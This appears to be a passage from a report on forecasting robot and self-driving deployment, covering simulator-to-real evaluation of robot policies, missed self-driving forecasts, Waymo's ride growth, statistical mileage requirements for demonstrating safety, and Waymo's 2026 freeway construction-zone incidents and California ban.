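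Even a close match between average scores can be partly luck. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026), a Spot robot searched a university floor for 11 kinds of object and succeeded in 45.5% of 66 trials, compared with 53.9% in simulation. But the simulated searches were in homes and covered only six kinds of object. On the real floor, Spot never found the microwave, the projector or the whiteboard marker, and an operator twice had to stop it from walking into glass.

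### SIMPLER and its re-test

Testing robot arms this way is harder, because an arm moves the objects it touches and the simulator has to predict where they go. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on data from real robots. The researchers put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements. They wanted SIMPLER to show which policy was better, but didn't expect it to reproduce exact success rates.

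SIMPLER's scores had an average correlation of 0.92 with real success across six policies, on tasks such as picking up a can and opening a drawer. This is encouraging, but three of the six policies were the same model saved at different stages of training, one of them near the beginning. It is much easier to tell a barely trained model from a fully trained one than to tell two good ones apart.

Li and colleagues also proposed a measure of ranking mistakes, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any other policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences over all policies. Confusing policies that succeed 20% and 80% of the time therefore counts far more than confusing policies that succeed 60% and 61% of the time. Both buildings in the invented table would receive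 a perfect score of zero, since the simulator never ranks a worse system above a better one.

SIMPLER did much worse with newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five policies, 1,115 real trials and 11,800 simulated ones. The average correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. Briefly training the policies on REALM's scenes raised its correlation to 0.88, presumably because unfamiliar graphics no longer hurt their performance. The re-test used a different robot and varied the lighting, layout, instructions and objects, so it does not contradict the 2024 result, but it shows that a good correlation for one group of policies may not hold for the next.

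### Digital copies and learned video models

Several teams have since tried to copy real scenes more closely. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned short videos of real rooms into simulated ones and reported an average correlation of 0.9. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) made a digital copy of a 3D-printed arm that costs about $150 in parts. Five policies that had never trained on real data from this setup ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real arm, in surroundings that were new to them. A random ordering would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching. However, some of the differences were small, with one policy beating another by 29 successes to 24 in 45 real trials each.

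Hickok also found that the simulator overstated every policy's success rate by 9 to 31 points. Because the error varied so much, subtracting a fixed amount would not recover the real rates.

Other results are weaker. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.58 for nine models. These correlations compare only the order of the models. All nine did worse on real robots, especially at jobs that need precise alignment or complicated contact, such as hanging up mugs and inserting tubes. Some teams have barely checked their simulators against real robots. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a real-world comparison of three policies on a single task, because the simulated scenes were so difficult to recreate accurately.

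Errors in simulated contact physics can also make a policy look worse than it is. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced one such error in RoboTwin, a benchmark for robot arms. After a policy put a can in a basket and let go, the physics software wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall. It pushed them apart in a single step, throwing the can out at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure. On five tasks that involved placing objects in containers or stacking them, 40 of the policy's 44 failures included such a jolt. Correcting the error raised the policy's successes from 89 to 98 in 100 new attempts, and the repaired simulator's ranking of five models followed their ranking on a real robot.

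Another approach is to replace the physics software with a world model that generates the robot's camera views. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator for this purpose and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The generator ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere during a grasp.

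World models can also inflate a policy's score. *ProWorld* (2026) describes how they may turn a missed grasp into a successful lift. Its developers added examples of failed grasps to the training data and reached a correlation of 0.95, although with only three policies and four tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 for eight policies, measured against a public leaderboard of real robot trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. In that last test, the world model received the policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, which makes the task easier because the policy never has to react to mistakes in the generated video.

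### Choosing a robot and forecasting its use

A simulator score is a good reason to prefer one policy to another if someone has checked the simulator against real trials, and the new policies and their operating conditions resemble those in the check. Kadian and colleagues needed a full working week of supervised robot time for a comparison that took under a minute in simulation, so a laboratory with a trustworthy simulator can try many more ideas. Simulated tests can also uncover faults that are dangerous to look for on a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues used a video model that predicted a policy would close a laptop without first moving the scissors lying on it, and then reproduced the mistake with props. Better simulators may therefore speed up deployment, although their scores cannot predict when it will happen.

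To estimate when a robot will be deployed, a forecaster would need to know how often it succeeds in real use and how often its customers need it to succeed. The best system in the six homes found its object on 90% of trips. At that rate, a hospital robot that made 50 trips a day would fail about five times. A correlation between simulated and real scores can't show whether a hospital would accept that many failures, or how long engineers would take to reduce them to one a month. If researchers repeated the same paired tests every year, forecasters could see how much real performance improved with each gain in simulation. The studies so far have mostly compared a single batch of systems, and SIMPLER's record suggests that researchers may have to measure the relationship again for each new batch.

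## Self-driving cars: the forecasts and what happened

Self-driving cars, unlike most robots, have a public record of dated forecasts for routine use that can be checked. From 2012 onwards, executives, engineers and sceptics named specific years in their predictions, and most of those years have now passed. Company forecasts were usually several years too early. But once a driverless taxi service worked, it grew about fifty-fold in less than three years.

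### The DARPA races and Google's first cars

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself along 142 miles of desert tracks between California and Nevada. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles before getting stuck. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours. The second race showed that a vehicle could follow a route over rough ground for hours without help, but the organisers supplied the route and kept other traffic away.

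DARPA held its third contest, the Urban Challenge, on a closed air base in November 2007. The vehicles had to obey California's traffic laws, park, and take turns at junctions with each other and with professionally driven cars. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course of about 60 miles. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, so it was much simpler than a real town.

Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and began its own project in 2009. When it made the project public in October 2010, its cars had driven 140,000 miles on ordinary roads, with a person ready to take the wheel. The company's founders had also picked ten difficult routes of 100 miles each, and the team completed all of them without human intervention. This was a demonstration, because the team could retry a route until it succeeded, whereas a taxi has to succeed on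 the first attempt with a passenger inside.

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel or pedals. Google's self-driving car project became a separate company, Waymo, the next year. Waymo began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat around Phoenix in 2017 and started charging passengers there in December 2018, with safety drivers on board. It opened a fully driverless service to the public there in October 2020. The deployment lag was therefore about five years from Mahan's ride and thirteen from the Urban Challenge.

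### Dated forecasts

These are some of the best-known forecasts, with the position when each came due:

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Target | Position at the target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars in a number of years you could "count on one hand" | 2017 | Invited families near Phoenix rode in Waymo vans with safety drivers |
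| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence | About 2020 | Waymo ran driverless taxis in some Phoenix suburbs |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Tesla drivers had to supervise their cars constantly |
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume" driverless car in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI still used safety drivers; it closed in 2022 |
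| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars would provide "the majority of Lyft rides" | 2021 | People drove almost all Lyft rides, and Lyft had sold its self-driving unit |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla would cross the US "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Tesla had not made the trip |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Its subsidiary Cruise would launch driverless taxis in dense cities | 2019 | Cruise had postponed the launch; it opened to the public in 2022 |
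| Musk, April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Tesla had none |
| Musk, July 2025 | Tesla ride-hailing would reach about half the US population | End of 2025 | Tesla offered rides in Austin and the San Francisco area, with employees in the cars |
| Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis with fixed stops and limited hours in a major US city, no earlier than 2022 | 2022 | Cruise opened a night-time service in San Francisco in February 2022 |
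| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, even in a limited area, no earlier than 2032 | 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 |

Urmson gave his forecast as a personal commitment and did not name a year. The Verge's *Teaching my kids never to drive* (2016) calculated from his son's age that the forecast allowed about five years. Urmson was more careful in 2016, when he told an audience that newspapers put the technology anywhere from three to thirty years away and that both figures were partly right. He expected it to appear first where the weather was good and the roads were easy. Waymo did start in the wide, sunny suburbs of Phoenix, and much of the country still has no service.

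The size of the error depended on what people had predicted. Brin and General Motors mainly predicted that a service would exist, and each was about three years early. Lyft and Musk predicted driverless cars in very large numbers, and those forecasts remain unfulfilled more than five years after their target dates. If this pattern is general, forecasters should allow much more extra time for predictions about scale than for predictions about a first service. However, this comparison uses only two forecasts of each kind, and predictions often become famous because they failed.

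Companies also had an incentive to name early dates, because they were recruiting engineers, raising money or selling cars. Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity from video, did not have that incentive. His first prediction was almost exactly right. His second was about eight years too cautious, with the qualification that Waymo's cars sometimes stop a short walk from the address a passenger enters. His doubt about company announcements helped him forecast accurately until a service was running, but then led him to underestimate progress.

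### Whether expert forecasts slipped steadily

Specialists surveyed in 2014 gave later dates than the companies did. At a symposium on automated vehicles in San Francisco, organisers asked about 500 experts when they would trust a driverless car to take their children to school. More than half said 2030 at the earliest, and about one in ten said never. The engineering society IEEE surveyed more than 200 experts, most of whom expected mass-produced cars to have no steering wheels by 2035. Both dates are still ahead, so these experts may yet prove too optimistic, but they avoided the mistakes that Ford and Lyft made two years later.

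To see whether expectations slip, researchers need to put the same question to similar people more than once. The slippage can then be written as

r = (D₂ − D₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where D₁ and D₂ are the dates that people expect when asked at times t₁ and t₂. If r is 0, the expected date stays put and the event gets nearer as time passes. If r is 1, the date moves back a year every year and the event never gets any closer. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed industry leaders in 2021 and 2023, and in those two years the expected dates for several kinds of automated driving moved back by two to three years. That gives a value of r between 1 and 1.5. Musk's forecasts slipped at a similar rate. Between December 2015 and April 2019, his target moved from the end of 2017 to the end of 2020, although he was describing a capable car in the first case and a large fleet in the second.

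In 2023, the leaders McKinsey surveyed expected large-scale driverless taxi services around 2030, later than they had predicted in the previous round. Two rounds are too few to show that the forecasts were slipping at a steady rate, and extending that trend into the future would have been a mistake. Waymo was already carrying the public without drivers, and its number of rides multiplied soon afterward. The number of paid rides was probably a better guide to the next three years than the record of missed dates.

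### The Lee–Avent bet

In November 2010, a month after Google revealed its cars, the journalists Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent bet $500 on how far the technology would get by the time Avent's infant daughter turned sixteen. Under the terms set out in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), Avent would win if someone with no driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, and sleep until it arrived. The car had to be generally available, either to buy or as a taxi, so a prototype or a limited trial would not count. Nobody could help guide it, from inside the car or remotely.

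Lee gave four reasons for expecting to win. The cars of 2010 still relied on a person in difficult situations and probably could not handle fog, rain or ice. Turning a prototype into a product nearly always takes longer than people expect, especially when a fault could kill someone. Juries would award large sums against manufacturers even if their cars were safer than human drivers. Regulators would be even more timid, since the public would blame them for deaths caused by a car they had approved but not for deaths that approval might have prevented. Lee thought sixteen years might be enough to overcome either the technical or the legal problems, but expected the two delays to add up because the legal argument would start only after prototypes had matched human safety records.

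Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026, as he reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Waymo was operating in ten metropolitan areas by then, but none lay between Washington and Philadelphia. Even if it had served that route, the two men might have argued about the ban on remote guidance. A Waymo car that cannot work out what to do contacts a human agent, who may draw a path around the obstacle (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

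Lee and Avent discussed the result on Lee's podcast, AI Summer, in *Ryan Avent on self-driving cars and the future of the labor market* (2026). According to the episode's summary, Lee was "right for the wrong reasons" because he had assumed that regulation would be a major obstacle. He had also guessed in 2010 that an authoritarian government in Asia, such as China's or Singapore's, would allow the cars first. Arizona allowed them first, and Baidu's paid driverless service in China followed about two years after Waymo's. Regulation did affect the route they chose, since Washington had still not authorised taxis without a person at the wheel. Of Lee's four reasons, the long process of turning a prototype into a product holds up best.

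Lee won the bet, but a slightly different question would have made Avent the winner. The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) summarised Avent's view as a belief that self-driving cars would be commercially available within 16 years, while Lee doubted that consumers would have them before the 2030s. By 2026, hundreds of thousands of people a week were paying to ride in them. Avent was right that self-driving taxis would exist but wrong about how widely they would spread. Lee's date was too late for riders, though not for people who wanted to buy a self-driving car.

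Another bet is still open, a $10,000 wager between the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood that is recorded in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* on the blog codinghorror. Carmack will win if people in major cities can ride in commercially available level 5 cars by January 1, 2030. Level 5 is the top of an industry scale and means that a car can do all the driving in all conditions, short of a natural disaster or other emergency. Waymo's cars would not qualify because they stay inside areas that the company has mapped and approved.

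### How Waymo grew

Waymo's early plans were as ambitious as its competitors'. In March 2018 it announced that it would put up to 20,000 Jaguar cars on the road in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo had about 700 cars in January 2025.

Its later forecast for a service that already worked was much better. In May 2023 Waymo was providing about 10,000 rides a week and expected ten times as many by the following summer. It announced 100,000 in August 2024. The growth since then looks like this:

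| Date | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | About 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| January 2025 | More than 150,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 |

New cities accounted for part of this. Waymo had commercial services in three cities at the start of 2025 and ten in March 2026 (Levin, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). It had 14 at the beginning of September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and 15 by the end of October.

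A tenfold increase in 22 months, from May 2024 to March 2026, is very fast for a business that needs cars, depots and cleaners in every city. But the percentage growth was already slowing. If rides rise from N₁ to N₂ over t months, the average doubling time is

d = t / log₂(N₂ / N₁)

Waymo's weekly rides increased fivefold between May 2024 and April 2025, doubling about every five months. The next doubling took eleven months. Waymo added 200,000 weekly rides in the first period and 250,000 in the second, so growth was closer to linear than exponential. Projecting the earlier doubling time forward from April 2025 would have given more than a million weekly rides by March 2026, twice the actual number.

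Waymo set itself a target of a million rides a week, and its *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) described the company as on a path to reach it by the end of 2026. To meet the target, Waymo had to double its weekly rides in the nine months from March, a little faster than it had last doubled them. In mid-November the company was still reporting more than half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

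Waymo's weekly rides probably exceed the figure the company repeats. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting service, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 6 million miles a week in late November, up from 3.9 million in the second quarter. FutureSearch estimates that weekly rides had reached between 550,000 and 700,000, and calls a million by the end of the year "highly improbable". Even at 700,000, rides would have grown since March at a rate that takes more than sixteen months to double. California banned driverless freeway trips in November, which led Waymo to suspend them nationwide and made the target harder to reach.

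*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from California's regulator to report that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. But July and August were weak, and rides for the whole third quarter were 3% below the second, while the cars drove 18% more miles. The cars had no passenger on board for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars around to prepare new areas, but the data do not show which explanation is right.

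The national figures also suggest that the fleet has grown faster than the number of rides. In January 2025, 700 cars gave 150,000 rides a week, or about 214 per car. Waymo's recall notices in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles. Even at 700,000 rides a week, that would be 156 per car, although some of the recalled vehicles may not have been carrying passengers.

Waymo still plans to expand quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took about a week in October. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. If it succeeds, it will be about five years late in reaching the fleet size it announced in 2018.

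The missed company dates are a reason to add several years to any launch date a company gives before anyone runs a driverless service. Waymo's later growth suggests that once the public is using a service every day, its recent growth is better evidence for forecasts than the industry's old failures, though the growth rate needs regular checking.

### Cruise, Tesla, China and driverless trucks

Waymo succeeded, but other companies with similar plans did much worse. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, and for a while it looked like Waymo's equal. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked down. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024 and moved the remaining engineers to driver assistance.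 A forecast of Cruise's 2025 rides based on its 2023 rides would have been completely wrong, because the service had shut down by then.

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it. In March 2026 Levin found that its robotaxis still served only Austin, and that only a limited number ran without a person on board. Tesla is trying to improve the driver-assistance software in the cars it already sells until they need no supervision. If this works, Tesla could expand faster than Waymo, because millions of these cars are already on the road. According to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Waymo argued in August 2026, without naming Tesla, that this approach leads to a "false summit". Amazon's Zoox was expanding pilot services in Las Vegas and San Francisco in spring 2026, using vehicles without a steering wheel.

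Baidu, the Chinese search company, is probably the largest operator outside the United States. It reported that its Apollo Go service had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, about six months after Waymo reported the same number. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, and WeRide started a commercial service in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. Because Baidu and Waymo reached a similar scale within months of each other, Waymo's growth is unlikely to be due only to something unique to Waymo or to American cities.

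Trucks are further behind. In October 2016 the start-up Otto sent a truckload of beer 120 miles down a Colorado highway while the driver sat in the sleeping compartment. Regular driverless freight on public highways began only in May 2025, when Aurora started carrying loads between Dallas and Houston. Aurora soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Another company, Kodiak, hauls sand for the oil industry in West Texas without drivers, largely on private roads. Late in 2025 each company had a few dozen driverless trucks at most, and Aurora was planning for hundreds by the end of 2026. In a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, the median forecast was that machines would drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027. The technology exists, but the forecast also depends on cost, and fleets this small provide little evidence about that.

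### The share of driving that is driverless

Waymo has grown very quickly but is still tiny compared with the driving it might replace. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, according to the Federal Highway Administration, or roughly 63 billion a week. Waymo's 6 million weekly miles, including those driven with nobody inside, are about one in every 10,000 of that total. Uber reported 3.5 billion trips worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, counting deliveries, or around 270 million a week. Waymo's half a million weekly rides are about 0.2% of that.

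Waymo has also not become an important source of income for its owner, Alphabet. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division containing Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division's revenue was 0.29% of Alphabet's total and had risen only 8% in a year. These figures include several other businesses, so they do not show what Waymo earns or loses on a ride.

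People without a licence in Phoenix or San Francisco can now take the kind of driverless taxi that Brin described, but the replacement of driving jobs has barely begun. If Waymo's mileage doubled every year and Americans drove no more than they do today, Waymo would take about ten years to reach a tenth of the country's driving.

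## Self-driving cars: why working demonstrations took so long to become a service

Google's cars had completed their 100-mile demonstration routes by 2010, ten years before Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public. A taxi service has to be far more reliable than a demonstration. A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average would finish 99% of 100-mile drives without one, so a reporter who rode in it for a day would probably see nothing wrong. But a fleet of these cars driving 6 million miles a week, as Waymo's fleet now does, would make about 600 such mistakes in that time.

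### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

A clean driving record is convincing only if a dangerous car would have been unlikely to achieve it. Let R be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and assume that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then

(1 − R)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Rn)

and the approximation is very close when R is small. A tester who wants to show with confidence C that the failure rate is below R needs enough miles that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 1 − C chance of completing them cleanly:

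e^(−Rn) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than R times per mile, a tester needs about 3/R miles without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For a rate of one failure in a million miles, that is about three million miles.

Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, applied this reasoning to traffic deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

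Showing that a car is ten times as reliable takes ten times as many miles, because the mileage required is inversely proportional to the failure rate. A team that has reached one failure in 10,000 miles needs to drive 30,000 miles without a failure to show it. The next tenfold improvement takes 300,000 miles to show, and the one after that takes three million. If the fleet stays the same size, each step takes ten times as long to confirm as the last, even if the engineers make the improvement just as quickly.

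Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to answer harder questions, all with 95% confidence:

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than human drivers', if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
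| The car's rate is 20% lower than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists similar estimates of 5 billion miles from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. This criticism is fair for the figures in the billions, but the 275 million figure comes from the simpler formula above, which does not use the bell curve.

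Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. In January 2020 Waymo announced a total of about 20 million, nearly all with a safety driver, and that October it opened its driverless service in Phoenix. It therefore started with less than a tenth of the miles required by RAND's easiest test for deaths. Kalra and Paddock had expected companies to need other evidence, and recommended simulation and small pilot services. A small service exposes few people to danger. At the human rate, a million miles of driving leads to about 0.01 deaths on average. The formula is therefore a better guide to how quickly a careful company can expand than to when it can begin.

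### What simulators contributed

Developers turned to simulation partly because real miles accumulate slowly. In July 2019 Waymo said its software had driven 10 billion miles in simulation, about 500 times the roughly 20 million miles its cars had driven on public roads by January 2020. Simulated miles can also be more useful than real ones, because engineers can skip uneventful driving and run only the difficult moments.

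The simplest method is to replay what a car's sensors recorded and see how new software would have driven through the same scene. Engineers can also alter the recording, for example by making a cyclist arrive half a second earlier, to turn one near miss into hundreds of variations. Other programs control the surrounding traffic, so simulated drivers brake or give way in response to the car. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a learned world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera and laser-scanner data for scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

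Simulation can also provide evidence about fatal crashes without putting anyone in danger. In 2021 Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from the area around Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every one. This is encouraging, but people had caused these crashes, often by speeding or driving drunk, so the sample could not include a crash that only a computer would cause.

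The limits of simulation are easier to see if we split the failure rate into parts:

R = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + u

Here p₁ is how often the car meets a particular situation per mile, such as a fallen tree, and q₁ is the chance that it fails when it does. Each later pair of terms describes another situation. The last term, u, is the rate of failures in situations that nobody has put into the simulator. In simulation, engineers can measure and reduce each q quickly, even for something that happens once in ten million miles, but they have to estimate each p from real roads. Simulated driving cannot measure u, and as engineers fix the situations they know about, u becomes a larger share of the remaining failures.

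A world model may reduce u by generating scenes that no engineer would have written, but someone still has to choose which ones to test and decide what the car should do in each. Expanding to new cities also adds new situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for as the company expanded to 15 cities.

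### Recorded driving and traffic that reacts

Developers often score driving software by comparing the path it predicts with the path a human driver took in a recording. Engineers call this open-loop testing, because the software's choices don't affect what happens next. These tests cost little to run, but the scores can be misleading. A model can score well by predicting that the car will carry on as before, which is usually right but disastrous when a child runs into the road. The tests also miss how small steering errors can compound. The recording continues from where the human driver was, but on a real road an error leaves the car slightly out of position, where the view is less like the software's training data and another error is more likely.

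Closed-loop testing requires simulated drivers that react to the software, because its actions change the scene. In a replayed recording, if the software brakes earlier than the human did, a truck behind it will drive straight through the car. The simulated drivers' reactions must also be realistic. If they are too polite, the software will appear to merge safely into gaps that real drivers would close.

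In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether both kinds of score improve as Waymo uses more data and computing. They used 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. They trained 84 models to predict, from the last five seconds of a scene, how up to eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds. The largest computing budget was more than 100 times the smallest.

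The prediction error fell with the amount of computing, C, roughly as

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a level below which the error does not seem to fall. Each tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the error above that level, so the gains get smaller in absolute terms. To make the best use of ten times the computing, the team needed a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing, and needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great deal of it to learn the less common situations.

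In the closed-loop test, each model drove an assigned route in 30-second simulated scenes. Some of the other road users followed recordings, and learned models controlled the rest. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or went much further or less far than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training increased, in line with the open-loop scores.

Earlier studies had found that models with good open-loop scores often did not do well in closed-loop driving. But those studies compared different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale of one design. The robot-arm simulator SIMPLER also gave its best correlation on a group of policies that included several versions of the same model.

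Waymo therefore has good reason to collect more data and buy more computing, but the curve does not show when a service will be safe enough. Both tests took place in software, and the researchers say they tested too narrow a range of computing to establish exactly how it relates to driving scores. Americans drive about 92 million miles for each traffic death. The whole dataset covers about 6% of that distance, so it probably contains very few of the events that matter most for safety.

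### The freeway restrictions of 2026

Waymo carried the public on city streets for five years before it opened freeway rides in November 2025. Developers had for years expected freeways to be the easy part, because they have no jaywalkers and no left turns across oncoming traffic, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

The first serious problems came the next spring. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars missed ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones. In May, seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that all seven did so on the same day. One passenger told CBS that his car sped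 up as it approached the construction and that police chased it.

Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June to update their software. According to the recall notice, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo's earlier recalls concerned flooded roads, school buses, chains and gates, and telephone poles (The American Bazaar, 2026). A fleet that drives millions of miles a week will encounter all of these, even though any one car will rarely have trouble with them.

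Freeway rides began to return on July 29 (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The incidents resumed about two months later, with at least eight between October 1 and November 6, according to a federal recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes two incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

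Waymo updated its software on November 6, and Wilkins reports that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. This may be the Burlingame incident reported with a different date. If it is a separate incident, the cars repeated the mistake after Waymo had tried to fix it.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and rides. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order became public on November 17. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections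 where a person directs traffic.

The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the DMV has set no date for a decision and that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The cars had not returned to freeway service when Planetizen covered the ban on November 30.

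Engineers had thought of closed lanes. The driving data that Baniodeh and colleagues used in 2025 included freeways and construction zones. But the cars had to handle construction zones on freeways, at high speed, where workers may set out cones and signs differently each night. A simulator can include construction zones and still leave out the arrangement that confuses the car.

The highway patrol incident is closer to an event that nobody modelled. Officers were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the vehicles behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police car. Most drivers would do the same, because they can guess what the officer wants. Waymo could add traffic breaks to its simulator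 now, but that would not help with the next unfamiliar instruction from a police officer.

Speed makes these mistakes more serious. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 95 feet per second, compared with 37 at 25 miles per hour, and its braking distance is nearly seven times as long. When the software can't handle a situation on a city street, the car can usually stop and wait for remote help, but stopping in a freeway lane creates a new danger.

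Waymo said that the US 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have affected its injury statistics. The DMV acted on the near misses instead of waiting for enough crashes to measure the risk, by which time construction workers might have been hurt.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers'

On city streets, Waymo's safety record is very good. Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026, with estimates for human drivers over the same distance. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes in the more serious category, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if the human estimate were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would still have had far fewer crashes.

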